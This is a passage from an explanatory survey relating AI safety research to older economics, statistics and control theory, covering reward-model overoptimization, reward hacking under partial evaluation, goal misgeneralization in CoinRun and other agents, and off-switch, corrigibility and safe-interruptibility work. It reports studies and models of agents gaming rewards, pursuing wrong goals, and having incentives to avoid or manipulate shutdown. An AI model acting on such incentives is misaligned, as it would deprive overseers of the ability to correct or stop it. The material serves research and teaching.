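best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*).

Here α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to the symbols in the wage contract above. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and the gain is back to zero at *d* = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then found that it held up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could be optimised against further before the gold score began to fall.

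One of their questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With *n* = 10, the proxy selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With *n* = 100, it selected a sentence about a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With *n* = 30,000, it selected a pothole, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. The curves are clean only when averaged over many questions.

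Gao and colleagues prove the regression formula in an appendix, where they treat the normal case as a standard fact about normal distributions. The formula implies that if independent normal noise were the only problem, the gold score could not have fallen as the proxy score rose. They therefore attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, meaning that optimisation had produced answers unlike those on which the proxy was trained.

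They cite Manheim and Garrabrant, Goodhart and Campbell, and they credit the familiar wording about measures and targets to Keith Hoskin in 1996. They again leave out Kerr, and Holmstrom and Milgrom, but it is hard to see what harm this did. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model explains why a strong incentive can backfire, but it does not predict how far one can safely optimise against a particular neural network, and their measurements were new.

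Later work has extended the curves and explained part of their shape. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits training methods that have no separate reward model, though a quadratic in *d* fitted about as well. Gao and colleagues had varied the amount of training data but found no clean rule for its effect. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived one in which the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*). Here *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the permitted KL divergence.

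The *K* part arises because the best of *n* draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the best of *n* produces a KL divergence of roughly log *n*, so the gain grows as √*K*. The *M* part arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers. The proxy has no information about the rest, so further optimisation eventually has no more information to use.

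Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For their smallest proxy, √log *M* accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, and √*M* for 80.3%. Log *M* accounted for 99.0%, too close to √log *M* to tell which fits better, but √log *M* fit significantly better for larger proxies trained on noiseless labels. Under either formula, peak gain grows slowly with more data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log *M* by only 40%.

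Aouad and colleagues trace the √*K* dependence to 2016 work by Daniel Russo and James Zou on selection bias in data analysis, which Gao and colleagues had not cited. But Aouad and colleagues cite Manheim and Garrabrant for Goodhart's law itself, and Goodhart no longer appears in the reference list.

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), a computer scientist and a legal scholar, apply the economics of contracts directly to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, meaning that they leave out circumstances that turn out to matter. Nobody can foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify every fact. Reward functions go wrong for similar reasons, because designers overlook possibilities, engineering is expensive, and nobody yet knows how to implement some rewards. Hadfield-Menell and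 Hadfield conclude that researchers should expect the reward to be wrong and design with that in mind.

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" applies the multitask result to AI and credits Holmstrom and Milgrom for it. Even "get coffee" is at least two tasks, since the robot must also avoid hurting people in the break room. The designers of a self-driving car can easily reward a fast journey, but they will struggle to reward the small courtesies that keep traffic moving. They may have to weaken the reward for speed to keep the car from neglecting those courtesies.

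Some parts of the economists' model don't carry over to AI. The risk term, which reflects a worker's dislike of variable income, has no obvious meaning for software, but Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that their analysis doesn't depend on risk aversion. The fixed wage is a bigger difficulty. It works because an employee arrives with habits, a conscience and some idea of what the job is for, but a network trained from scratch with no reward learns nothing useful. A language model that has already learned from human text is somewhere in between, and optimising it only lightly is a fair counterpart to a weak bonus. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on KL divergence worked much like stopping the training early.

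Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard this missing background as the main problem. Suppose a worker is hired to carry boxes across a room under a contract that doesn't mention the vase in the way. The worker walks around the vase because law, custom and the prospect of blame supply the missing term, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building machines that can predict what a community would condemn and treat that condemnation as a penalty. Legal scholars had already studied how outside norms complete a contract, but making a machine consult those norms was a new research problem.

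Their reference list is nearly the reverse of Manheim and Garrabrant's. It includes Holmstrom and Milgrom, Baker and dozens of other economists and lawyers, but not Goodhart, Campbell or Kerr. LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, took up the comparison with full credit and argued that AI also offers lessons for regulating companies. A company that maximises profit under explicit rules tends to end up at the edge of what those rules permit. Since AI systems that learn from data have outperformed those built from hand-written rules, they suggest that broad principles may govern companies better than precise regulations.

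### A multitask model for AI agents

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapted the multitask model to AI systems in more detail. In their model a piece of work has *N* qualities, such as accuracy and brevity, and the evaluators check only *K* of them. The system divides a fixed budget of effort among all *N*, with diminishing returns on each. Quality *i* has importance *w*ᵢ to the designer and, if evaluators check it, weight *r*ᵢ in the reward. The system behaves as if the weight of quality *i* were

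λ*r*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ if evaluators check it, and

(1 − λ)*w*ᵢ if they don't.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to goals the system has absorbed from its designers.

Suppose two qualities matter equally, with *w* = 1 for each, and there are ten units of effort to divide between them. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. Evaluators check only the first, with *r* = 1, and λ is ½, so the effective weights are 1 and ½. Effort is then proportional to the square of the effective weight, so the first quality gets 8 units and the second gets 2. Total quality is √8 + √2 ≈ 4.24, compared with 2√5 ≈ 4.47 for the best split, 5 and 5.

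Wang and Huang's first proposition generalises this. As long as every quality gets some effort, the unchecked ones get less than the designer would want, and the overall result is worse. They describe this as an instance of Holmstrom and Milgrom's result.

They present as new a distortion index, the effective weight of a quality divided by its true weight. Employers rarely know exactly how a performance measure responds to each part of a job, but developers can inspect a reward model and calculate the index before they release anything. The index is useful, but the corollary that interprets it is wrong as stated. According to the corollary, a checked quality gets too much effort when its index is above 1 and too little when it is below 1. In the example, the first quality has an index of exactly 1 but gets 8 instead of 5. Lowering *r* to 0.8 reduces the index to 0.9, which should mean too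 little effort, but the first quality still gets about 7.6. The corollary does not account for the shared budget. Effort withdrawn from the unchecked quality has to go to other qualities, so the line between too much and too little effort depends on all the weights together.

The second proposition concerns agents that use tools. Wang and Huang assume that pairs of tools can interact, and that each interaction adds a quality worth checking. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities and 100 tools give at least 5,050. Evaluators who add ten checks per tool can cover every quality with 10 tools but at most a fifth with 100, and the share keeps falling towards zero as tools are added. The arithmetic is correct, but it ignores how important each quality is, and missing many minor qualities may matter less than missing an essential one. It also doesn't establish Wang and Huang's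 further claim that reward hacking grows worse without limit. They report no experiments, but they suggest giving the same model more tools and measuring the qualities that nobody is grading.

Wang and Huang also conjecture that, above some level of capability, an agent gains more by making its work hard to evaluate than by doing it well. They call the range below this threshold the Goodhart regime and the range above it the Campbell regime. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model already allowed for agents who manipulate the measure, for example by doctoring accounts, so the new part is the threshold, and Wang and Huang have not proved that it exists.

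Wang and Huang credit the economists for the multitask result but don't cite Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, whose AI safety paper had applied it to reward design eight years earlier. They also name their two regimes after Goodhart and Campbell without citing either.

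## Goal misgeneralization, distribution shift and causal inference

AI safety researchers use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one, which can happen even if its reward is correct. It happens under distribution shift, a difference between the data a system is trained on and the data it is used on. Statisticians had been publishing on distribution shift for about twenty years before the safety term appeared, so critics can reasonably ask whether the term describes anything new.

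### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

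Even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it, so the researchers used an invisible coin to estimate how often such an agent would miss it. The trained agent missed the visible coin only somewhat less often. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment, and their agent scored almost the same whether or not it could see the coin.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on levels where the coin's position sometimes varied. Randomising it in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures, and randomising it more often reduced them further. In Shah and colleagues' version, varying the position over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

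### Covariate shift and the missing levels

The best-studied kind of distribution shift is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for each input doesn't. In symbols, *p*(*x*) changes while *p*(*y*|*x*) stays fixed. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proposed a correction that gives each training example the weight

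*w*(*x*) = *p*test(*x*) / *p*train(*x*).

Suppose 90% of a model's training photographs show daytime scenes, but only half of the photographs it is later used on do. Each daytime training photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each night-time one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weights matter if the model is too simple to be accurate on both kinds, because they determine which kind it will be accurate on. With enough data, a flexible model can be accurate on both without them.

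In the original CoinRun training, levels with the coin in the middle had probability zero, so their weight has a zero in the denominator and is undefined. If 2% of the training levels have randomly placed coins and all of the test levels do, the weight is about 50. Langosco and colleagues didn't apply any weights, and with a large network they didn't need to. (The comparison is a little loose, since it treats the best action as the "right answer", and an agent's actions affect which inputs it sees next.)

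Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked how much worse a classifier can do when it moves from a source domain, such as one person's email, to a target domain, such as someone else's. Let εₛ(*h*) and εₜ(*h*) be the error rates of a rule *h* in the source and the target. Apart from a term for the limited size of the samples, they proved that

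εₜ(*h*) ≤ εₛ(*h*) + ½*d* + λ.

Here λ is the lowest combined error that any single available rule achieves in the two domains. If λ is large, no available rule does well in both. The divergence *d* is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of rules, between how often the two rules disagree in the source and how often they disagree in the target.

To simplify, suppose that each level of CoinRun calls for one yes-or-no choice, and that "go to the coin" and "go to the end" agree on every training level and disagree on every test level. Their rate of disagreement goes from 0 to 1, so *d* is 2. "Go to the coin" is right everywhere, so λ is 0. An agent that has learned "go to the end" has a training error of 0, and the bound on its test error is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. Its perfect training score therefore doesn't guarantee that it will get any test level right, and it in fact gets every one wrong.

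One can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples, so unlabelled examples from the new domain are useful. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning on the test levels, where it received no reward information, and learned to go for the coin.

### Finding causes by varying the conditions

Causal inference can help choose between rules that fit the data equally well, if the data come from varied conditions. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts with a quantity *Y*, a list of variables that might cause it, and data from several environments, such as different experiments. The relationship between *Y* and the full set of its direct causes is the same in every environment, unless someone interferes with *Y* itself. Other variables may predict *Y* well in one environment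 and badly in another. The method tests every set of variables, keeps the sets whose relationship with *Y* doesn't detectably change, and reports only the variables that all of those sets share.

A small model in Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, shows why changing conditions help. *X*₁ causes *Y*, and *Y* causes *X*₂:

*X*₁ = noise with variance σ²

*Y* = *X*₁ + noise with variance σ²

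*X*₂ = *Y* + noise with variance 1.

The best slope for predicting *Y* from *X*₁ is always 1, but the best slope for predicting it from *X*₂ is σ²/(σ² + ½), which depends on the environment.

| Predictor | Slope when σ² = 10 | Slope when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| *X*₁, the cause | 1 | 1 |
| *X*₂, the effect | 0.952 | 0.976 |

Ordinary regression on the pooled data relies mostly on *X*₂, because it is the more accurate predictor. The predictions go badly wrong if something else starts to change *X*₂.

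Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that also works on images, where the inputs are pixels and nobody has listed the causes. Invariant risk minimization trains a network to find a representation Φ of the input such that a single classifier *w*, applied to Φ, is the best possible in every environment. Among the representations that meet this condition, it looks for the one with the lowest total error. If 80% of the cows in one set of photographs stand on grass and 90% in another, the change shows that grass is an unreliable sign of a cow.

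Neither method can help with the original CoinRun levels. The coin is at the end of all 100,000, so "go to the coin" and "go to the end" work equally well in every group, however the levels are divided. Peters and colleagues discuss the case of identical environments, where every set of variables passes the test under standard assumptions. The method reports only the variables that all passing sets share, so it reports no causes. The agent had to act on some rule, and it learned one of the two. The older theory therefore explains the central fact about CoinRun, that the training data could not determine the goal, even with more levels of the same kind.

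It doesn't explain which goal the agent learns or how much variation it needs. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. They then trained other mice with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. This ruled out the corner as the goal, but the mice kept relying on location until the region was quite large, whereas in CoinRun, changing 2% of the levels had been enough. The difference presumably comes from inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to arrive at some solutions rather than others, and neither the bound nor the causal methods predict it.

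### Competence in pursuit of the wrong goal

Safety researchers reply that error rates don't distinguish an agent that gets stuck against a wall from one that skilfully goes to the wrong place. Both count as errors in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, but the second can do much more damage.

In an example from Shah and colleagues, an agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training it shared the world with a bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced the bot with one that always went in a wrong order. The agent followed this one too and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe its rewards. It did far worse than an agent acting at random. When the researchers turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck, and an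 agent that does nothing scores about zero.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that if an agent plans using a model of the world and has the wrong goal, a better model makes the agent more effective at pursuing that goal. Measures that normally improve generalization could then be useless or even harmful.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell the two kinds of failure apart. They calculate how probable the system's path would be if it came from an agent pursuing some goal, and how probable if it came from a "device" that reacts mechanically to whatever is in front of it. They tried this on artificial paths through a 20 × 20 grid. The probability of an agent was 0.9999 for paths that led reliably to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable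 in larger environments, so the method is more a definition than a usable test.

The older theory could accommodate part of this reply, because a statistician can weight errors differently, for example by assigning a loss of 10 to following the wrong bot and a loss of 0 to standing still. But a loss only measures how bad the result was. Someone who knows that the agent follows whichever bot is present can predict its next mistake and choose a test that will expose it.

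### Underspecification and shortcuts

Two papers from 2020 come much closer to goal misgeneralization than the theory of covariate shift does. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with transmission rate β and average infectious period *D*. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early data determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.4 and *D* is 5 days, and also if β is 0.3 and *D* is 10 days. The early curves are the same, but at the peak about 15% of the population is infected in the first case and 30% in the second.

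They found the same problem in real data. They built 1,000 models to predict eye pressure from genetic variants. The models differed only in which of several closely correlated variants they used, and all did about equally well on British patients. A model's accuracy on those patients barely predicted its accuracy on patients from other backgrounds (rank correlation 0.135).

CoinRun fits this definition exactly, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge. D'Amour and colleagues stress that arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used to start training, can determine which model results. In CoinRun, by contrast, the agent learned to go right every time, whatever the starting numbers, so chance doesn't explain the behavior.

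Shortcut learning fits that pattern better. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes, so it could only guess when the positions changed. The experiment is nearly the same as the CoinRun one, which came a year later, except that it uses still pictures.

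Geirhos and colleagues had also anticipated part of the safety researchers' reply. They wrote that such networks do generalise, but that the problem is "a failure to generalise in the intended direction". They discuss agents too, but their main examples there are faulty rewards, such as a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. They also advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut explains the result. By that standard, "keep going right and jump over things" is a goal only in a weak sense.

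Shah and colleagues weaken their case for treating goal misgeneralization as a separate concept when they extend it to image classifiers. They suggest that a skin-cancer classifier that responds to rulers in the photographs can be seen as having the misgeneralized goal of detecting rulers. Dermatologists had reported that failure in 2018. If detecting rulers counts as a goal, then goal misgeneralization is largely shortcut learning under another name. The concept is more useful if researchers reserve it for agents, because an agent can pursue a wrong goal through many actions and reach situations that no single misclassification would produce.

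### Language models

In one experiment, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer asked for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. When they asked Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it first asked what 6 was. It had learned to ask at least one question because every example contained one.

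Their other language-model case is doubtful. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned from harmless questions to be informative, and then answered harmful ones the same way. But OpenAI had told its human raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have rewarded the advice. In that case the reward was at fault and the model had generalised correctly. It can be hard to tell which happened when the reward comes from human raters.

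The 2026 experiments on o3 by Højmark and colleagues, described earlier, avoided part of this difficulty. In ordinary training, "do what the developers want" and "do what the grader rewards" usually recommend the same answer, just as the coin and the end of the level coincided. The invented documents made them recommend different answers. Langosco and colleagues would not count reward-seeking as goal misgeneralization, because they reserve the term for agents that score badly on the reward used in training, and a model that seeks reward scores well. By contrast, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the reward itself, as a kind of goal misgeneralization. On either definition, researchers can find out what such a model has learned only by constructing cases in which the possible goals conflict.

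### What the two papers cite

The published version of Langosco and colleagues' paper cites a 2009 book on dataset shift, the paper on invariant risk minimization, D'Amour and colleagues, and Geirhos and colleagues. It describes goal misgeneralization as a type of generalization failure and suggests that invariance methods, one of which co-author David Krueger had developed, might help prevent it. The paper doesn't cite Shimodaira, Ben-David or Peters, but a reader can easily find them through the works it cites. Its claim that no earlier academic work had focused on goal misgeneralization holds for reinforcement learning, though the stars-and-moons example in Geirhos and colleagues' paper is a close precedent.

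Shah and colleagues cite less. They mention D'Amour and colleagues and several medical examples of spurious correlation, but not Geirhos and colleagues, invariant risk minimization, Peters, Shimodaira or Ben-David's work on domains, though they do cite a textbook Ben-David co-wrote. Omitting Geirhos and colleagues is the most serious gap, since they had already collected many similar cases and discussed why networks learn some rules rather than others.

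The omissions probably did little harm to the proposed remedies. Shah and colleagues recommend more varied training data, which the theory of invariance also supports. They also suggest keeping every model that fits the training data and asking a human when the models disagree. This resembles Peters and colleagues' method, which leaves a cause unnamed when the data can't identify it, but Shah and colleagues arrived at it through other academic work from 2010 and 2011 on systems that detect when they can't predict reliably.

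Langosco and colleagues first called goal misgeneralization "objective robustness failure". They switched to Shah and colleagues' term partly so that the phenomenon wouldn't have two names.

### An argument over finite factored sets

People argued more directly about causal inference in the comments under Casper's forum post about reinvented work. One commenter complained that the forums' knowledge of causality was "frozen at Pearl's 2008 textbook", meaning the standard work by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Commenters then argued about finite factored sets, a mathematical framework by Scott Garrabrant, who also co-wrote the classification of Goodhart effects. Most causal methods start with a list of variables. Garrabrant wanted to work without one, and so do academics in causal representation learning, who try to find suitable causal variables in raw data such as pixels.

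For example, suppose it rains on 20% of days, and a rain sensor is wrong on 10% of days, whatever the weather. The usual graph methods can't determine from a table of weather and readings alone which came first. But the table also defines a third variable, whether the sensor is wrong. This variable is independent of the weather but not of the reading, since the sensor is wrong on 31% of the days when it reports rain and on 3% of the days when it reports none. In Garrabrant's framework, this pattern implies that the weather came before the reading.

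A second commenter had understood the critic to mean that academics already had Garrabrant's results. The commenter had skimmed the survey of causal representation learning that the critic linked to, found nothing beyond Pearl's usual account, and asked for a specific page. The critic agreed that the framework was different and said that only the question was the same. But the critic added that hundreds of researchers were working on that question, that he or she had never seen a post on finite factored sets mention them, and that people who don't know a field are unlikely to improve on it.

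The critic dropped the charge of rediscovery but kept the charge of thin citation. The point about unlikely improvements is a reasonable guess about research in general but not evidence about this framework, and the critic named no theorem that Garrabrant had missed. Skimming one introductory survey doesn't show that the field lacks the result either. Peters and colleagues list methods, going back to 2006, for inferring causal direction from extra assumptions, such as noise that isn't normally distributed. Those methods might have been a better place to look, and several of them rely on the same clue as the rain sensor, noise that is independent of the cause but not of the effect.

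## The off-switch problem, control theory and human supervision of machines

An AI system that has learned the wrong goal may do little harm if people can switch it off in time. But almost any goal gives a system that plans ahead a reason to keep running. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is off. Safety researchers call this the shutdown problem or the off-switch problem, and since about 2015 they have looked for designs that remove that reason. Statisticians had already proved the theorem behind one of the best-known proposals, and engineers and psychologists had spent decades studying how to supervise automatic machines.

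### A robot that can ask first

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduced the problem to a single decision. A robot whose only aim is to do what is best for a certain human is considering an action, but it is unsure of the action's value to her, *U*. It has three options.

1. It can act at once, which is worth E[*U*], the average of *U* over the robot's beliefs.
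2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can propose the action and wait, and the human then either allows it or switches the robot off.

The human knows *U*. If she is rational, she allows the action when *U* is positive and switches the robot off when *U* is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* and never less than 0,

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

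Waiting is therefore at least as good as either of the other two options, and strictly better than both if the robot is unsure whether *U* is positive or negative.

Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the human never errs, waiting for her decision is worth 6, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one. If she errs with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*. This is less than 2 when *e* is above 0.4, so the robot does better by acting without her if she errs more than 40% of the time.

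That 40% is also how often the robot would be wrong if it always acted. With equal stakes on both sides, waiting for the human helps only if the human errs less often than the robot would alone, so the more confident the robot is, the more reliable the human must be.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect judge | Human error rate at which waiting stops paying |
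|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

For a normally distributed *U* with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula for Δ, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative:

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action of value *U*, π′ is the slope of that function, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her decisions depend strongly on *U*. If she switched the robot off at random, the slope would be zero and only the loss would remain. The paper's example is that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer its passenger an off switch.

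Designers can't solve the off-switch problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what the human wants can't choose a sensible action to propose. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

### The value of information

Decision theorists know the inequality in the Off-Switch Game as a case of the value of information, the theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The standard reference is a three-page note by the statistician I. J. Good from 1967, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof. An agent who has to choose now takes the option *j* with the highest expected utility. If she can first make an observation with possible outcomes *k*, she can choose the best option for each outcome separately. Then

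Σₖ P(*k*) maxⱼ E[*u*ⱼ | *k*] ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(*k*) E[*u*ⱼ | *k*].

The left side can't be smaller, because she could always pick the same option whatever she observed. In the Off-Switch Game, the options are acting and switching off, and the observation is the human's decision. In the example, observing that decision raises the robot's expected value from 2 to 6, so the information is worth 4.

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell compared sources of information more generally. He called one experiment more informative than another if every risk attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. This holds exactly when one can reproduce the second experiment's results by adding noise to the first's. Theorists call adding noise in this way garbling. A human who errs 20% of the time is a garbled version of a perfect judge, so the robot can't gain more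 from consulting her than from consulting the perfect judge.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the connection by calling their reasoning "exactly analogous to the theorem of non-negative expected value of information", but they cite no source for the theorem. Neither Good nor Blackwell is among their 13 references. They do cite the standard AI textbook by Peter Norvig and Russell, a co-author of the paper. The textbook explains the value of information, but they cite it for something else. This is a mild case of thin citation, since a reader who doesn't know the theorem can at least search for its name.

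It isn't obvious whom they should have credited. Torsell reports that Leonard Savage proved the theorem in 1954, and that the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson published closely related arguments in 1931. Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, left an unpublished note with a similar proof, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms found in an archive in 1986. Good's note is a rediscovery too, although he acknowledged two statistics books from the 1960s.

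Reading Good would also have been useful, because his assumptions show where the Off-Switch Game can fail. Someone who makes an observation can ignore it, but a robot that waits must accept the human's decision. If the human in the example errs half the time, her decision carries no information. Good's agent would disregard it and get 2, while the robot that defers to her gets 6 − 5 = 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claim the analogy only for a rational human, and it does not hold for a fallible one.

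Good also assumed that the agent loses nothing by making the observation. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results about the Off-Switch Game need the same assumption. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), Neth gives two more reasons why an AI might not defer. Unlike Good's agent, it might not value learning. Or it might value learning but not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

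The later work has also repaired some of the missing credit. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the AI knows which version its code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

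| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person refuses on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is +2, so the overall average is 1. They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even an AI that shares a rational person's aims can have a reason to act without asking her.

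Giving the person more information can't lower the expected payoff if she and the AI both play optimally, but Garber and colleagues found cases in which it makes the AI ask her less often. A person who doesn't consider what the AI's question reveals can even do worse with more information. They credit their theorem about payoffs, which uses garbling, to a 2010 paper by the game theorists Ehud Lehrer, Dinah Rosenberg and Eran Shmaya, and describe it as the two-player counterpart of the value-of-information theorem. Russell is also a co-author of this paper, so one of the original team did eventually connect the game to the older literature.

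### Indifference to the button

*The Off-Switch Game* deals with a machine's incentive to act without asking. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had started from a machine's incentive to influence whether anyone presses the shutdown button. They call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. A corrigible system must also not deceive its programmers, it should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and any new systems it builds must be corrigible too.

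"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) describes an agent with a shutdown button and two utility functions, one for normal work and one that rewards shutting down after somebody presses the button. If normal work is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 4, the agent gains when nobody presses the button, but if shutting down is worth 15, it gains when somebody does.

Soares and colleagues examined a remedy called utility indifference, based on an idea of Stuart Armstrong's. It adds a correction to the utility of shutting down, which depends on the agent's first action *a*:

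*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | not pressed, *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | pressed, *a*],

where *U*ₙ is the utility of normal work and *U*ₛ that of shutting down. In the example the correction is +6 in the first case and −5 in the second, so both outcomes are worth 10. The agent will no longer give up any utility from normal work to change the chance that somebody presses the button.

The remedy has two defects. The agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it won't give up anything, however small, to ensure that a machine it builds will obey a shutdown command. It can also gain by pressing the button itself after bad news. Suppose heads on a coin toss is worth 10 and tails is worth 0, for an average of 5. If the agent commits to pressing the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, and both outcomes then count as 10 under the formula. Soares and colleagues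 cited the philosopher David Lewis, who had criticised a theory of rational choice for recommending this kind of news management. They concluded that the shutdown problem was still open.

They had also considered making the agent uncertain about its goal, the approach Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a year later, but thought it inadequate. Their example is an agent that is supposed to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. It would study which drugs work best and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the right goal. This is close to Neth's second reason and remains a serious objection to relying on uncertainty alone.

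*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes an incentive that a system can acquire during training. In its example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, the operator shuts it down and brings it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which the operator never intended.

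Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour and ask which learning methods would ignore it. Two standard methods estimate the value of each action slightly differently. Q-learning adds the reward just received to the value of the best action available next, while Sarsa adds it to the value of the action the robot actually takes next. On rainy days the robot's next action is the forced shutdown, so, leaving aside later rewards and any discount for delay, Sarsa values a trip outside at 0.5 and Q-learning values it at 1.

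"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proves that Q-learning eventually learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again, and that Sarsa does not unless it is slightly modified. The proof applies only in the long run, and only if interruptions leave the agent enough chances to try every action in every state.

### How control engineers supervise machines

In the 1980s the engineers Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed a theory of supervisory control. They described a machine, called the plant, by the sequences of events it can produce, such as starting, finishing and breaking down. A supervisor watches these events and can disable some of them, while the rest are uncontrollable. A specification of acceptable behaviour is controllable if no uncontrollable event can take the plant from acceptable to unacceptable behaviour.

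Suppose a machine drops finished parts into a tray that holds one part. The supervisor can keep the machine from starting, but nothing can stop it once it has started. The specification "the tray never overflows" isn't controllable, because it lets the machine start while the tray is full. The supervisor needs the stricter rule "never start while the tray is full". Ramadge and Wonham proved that every specification has a largest controllable part and showed how to compute it for finite models.

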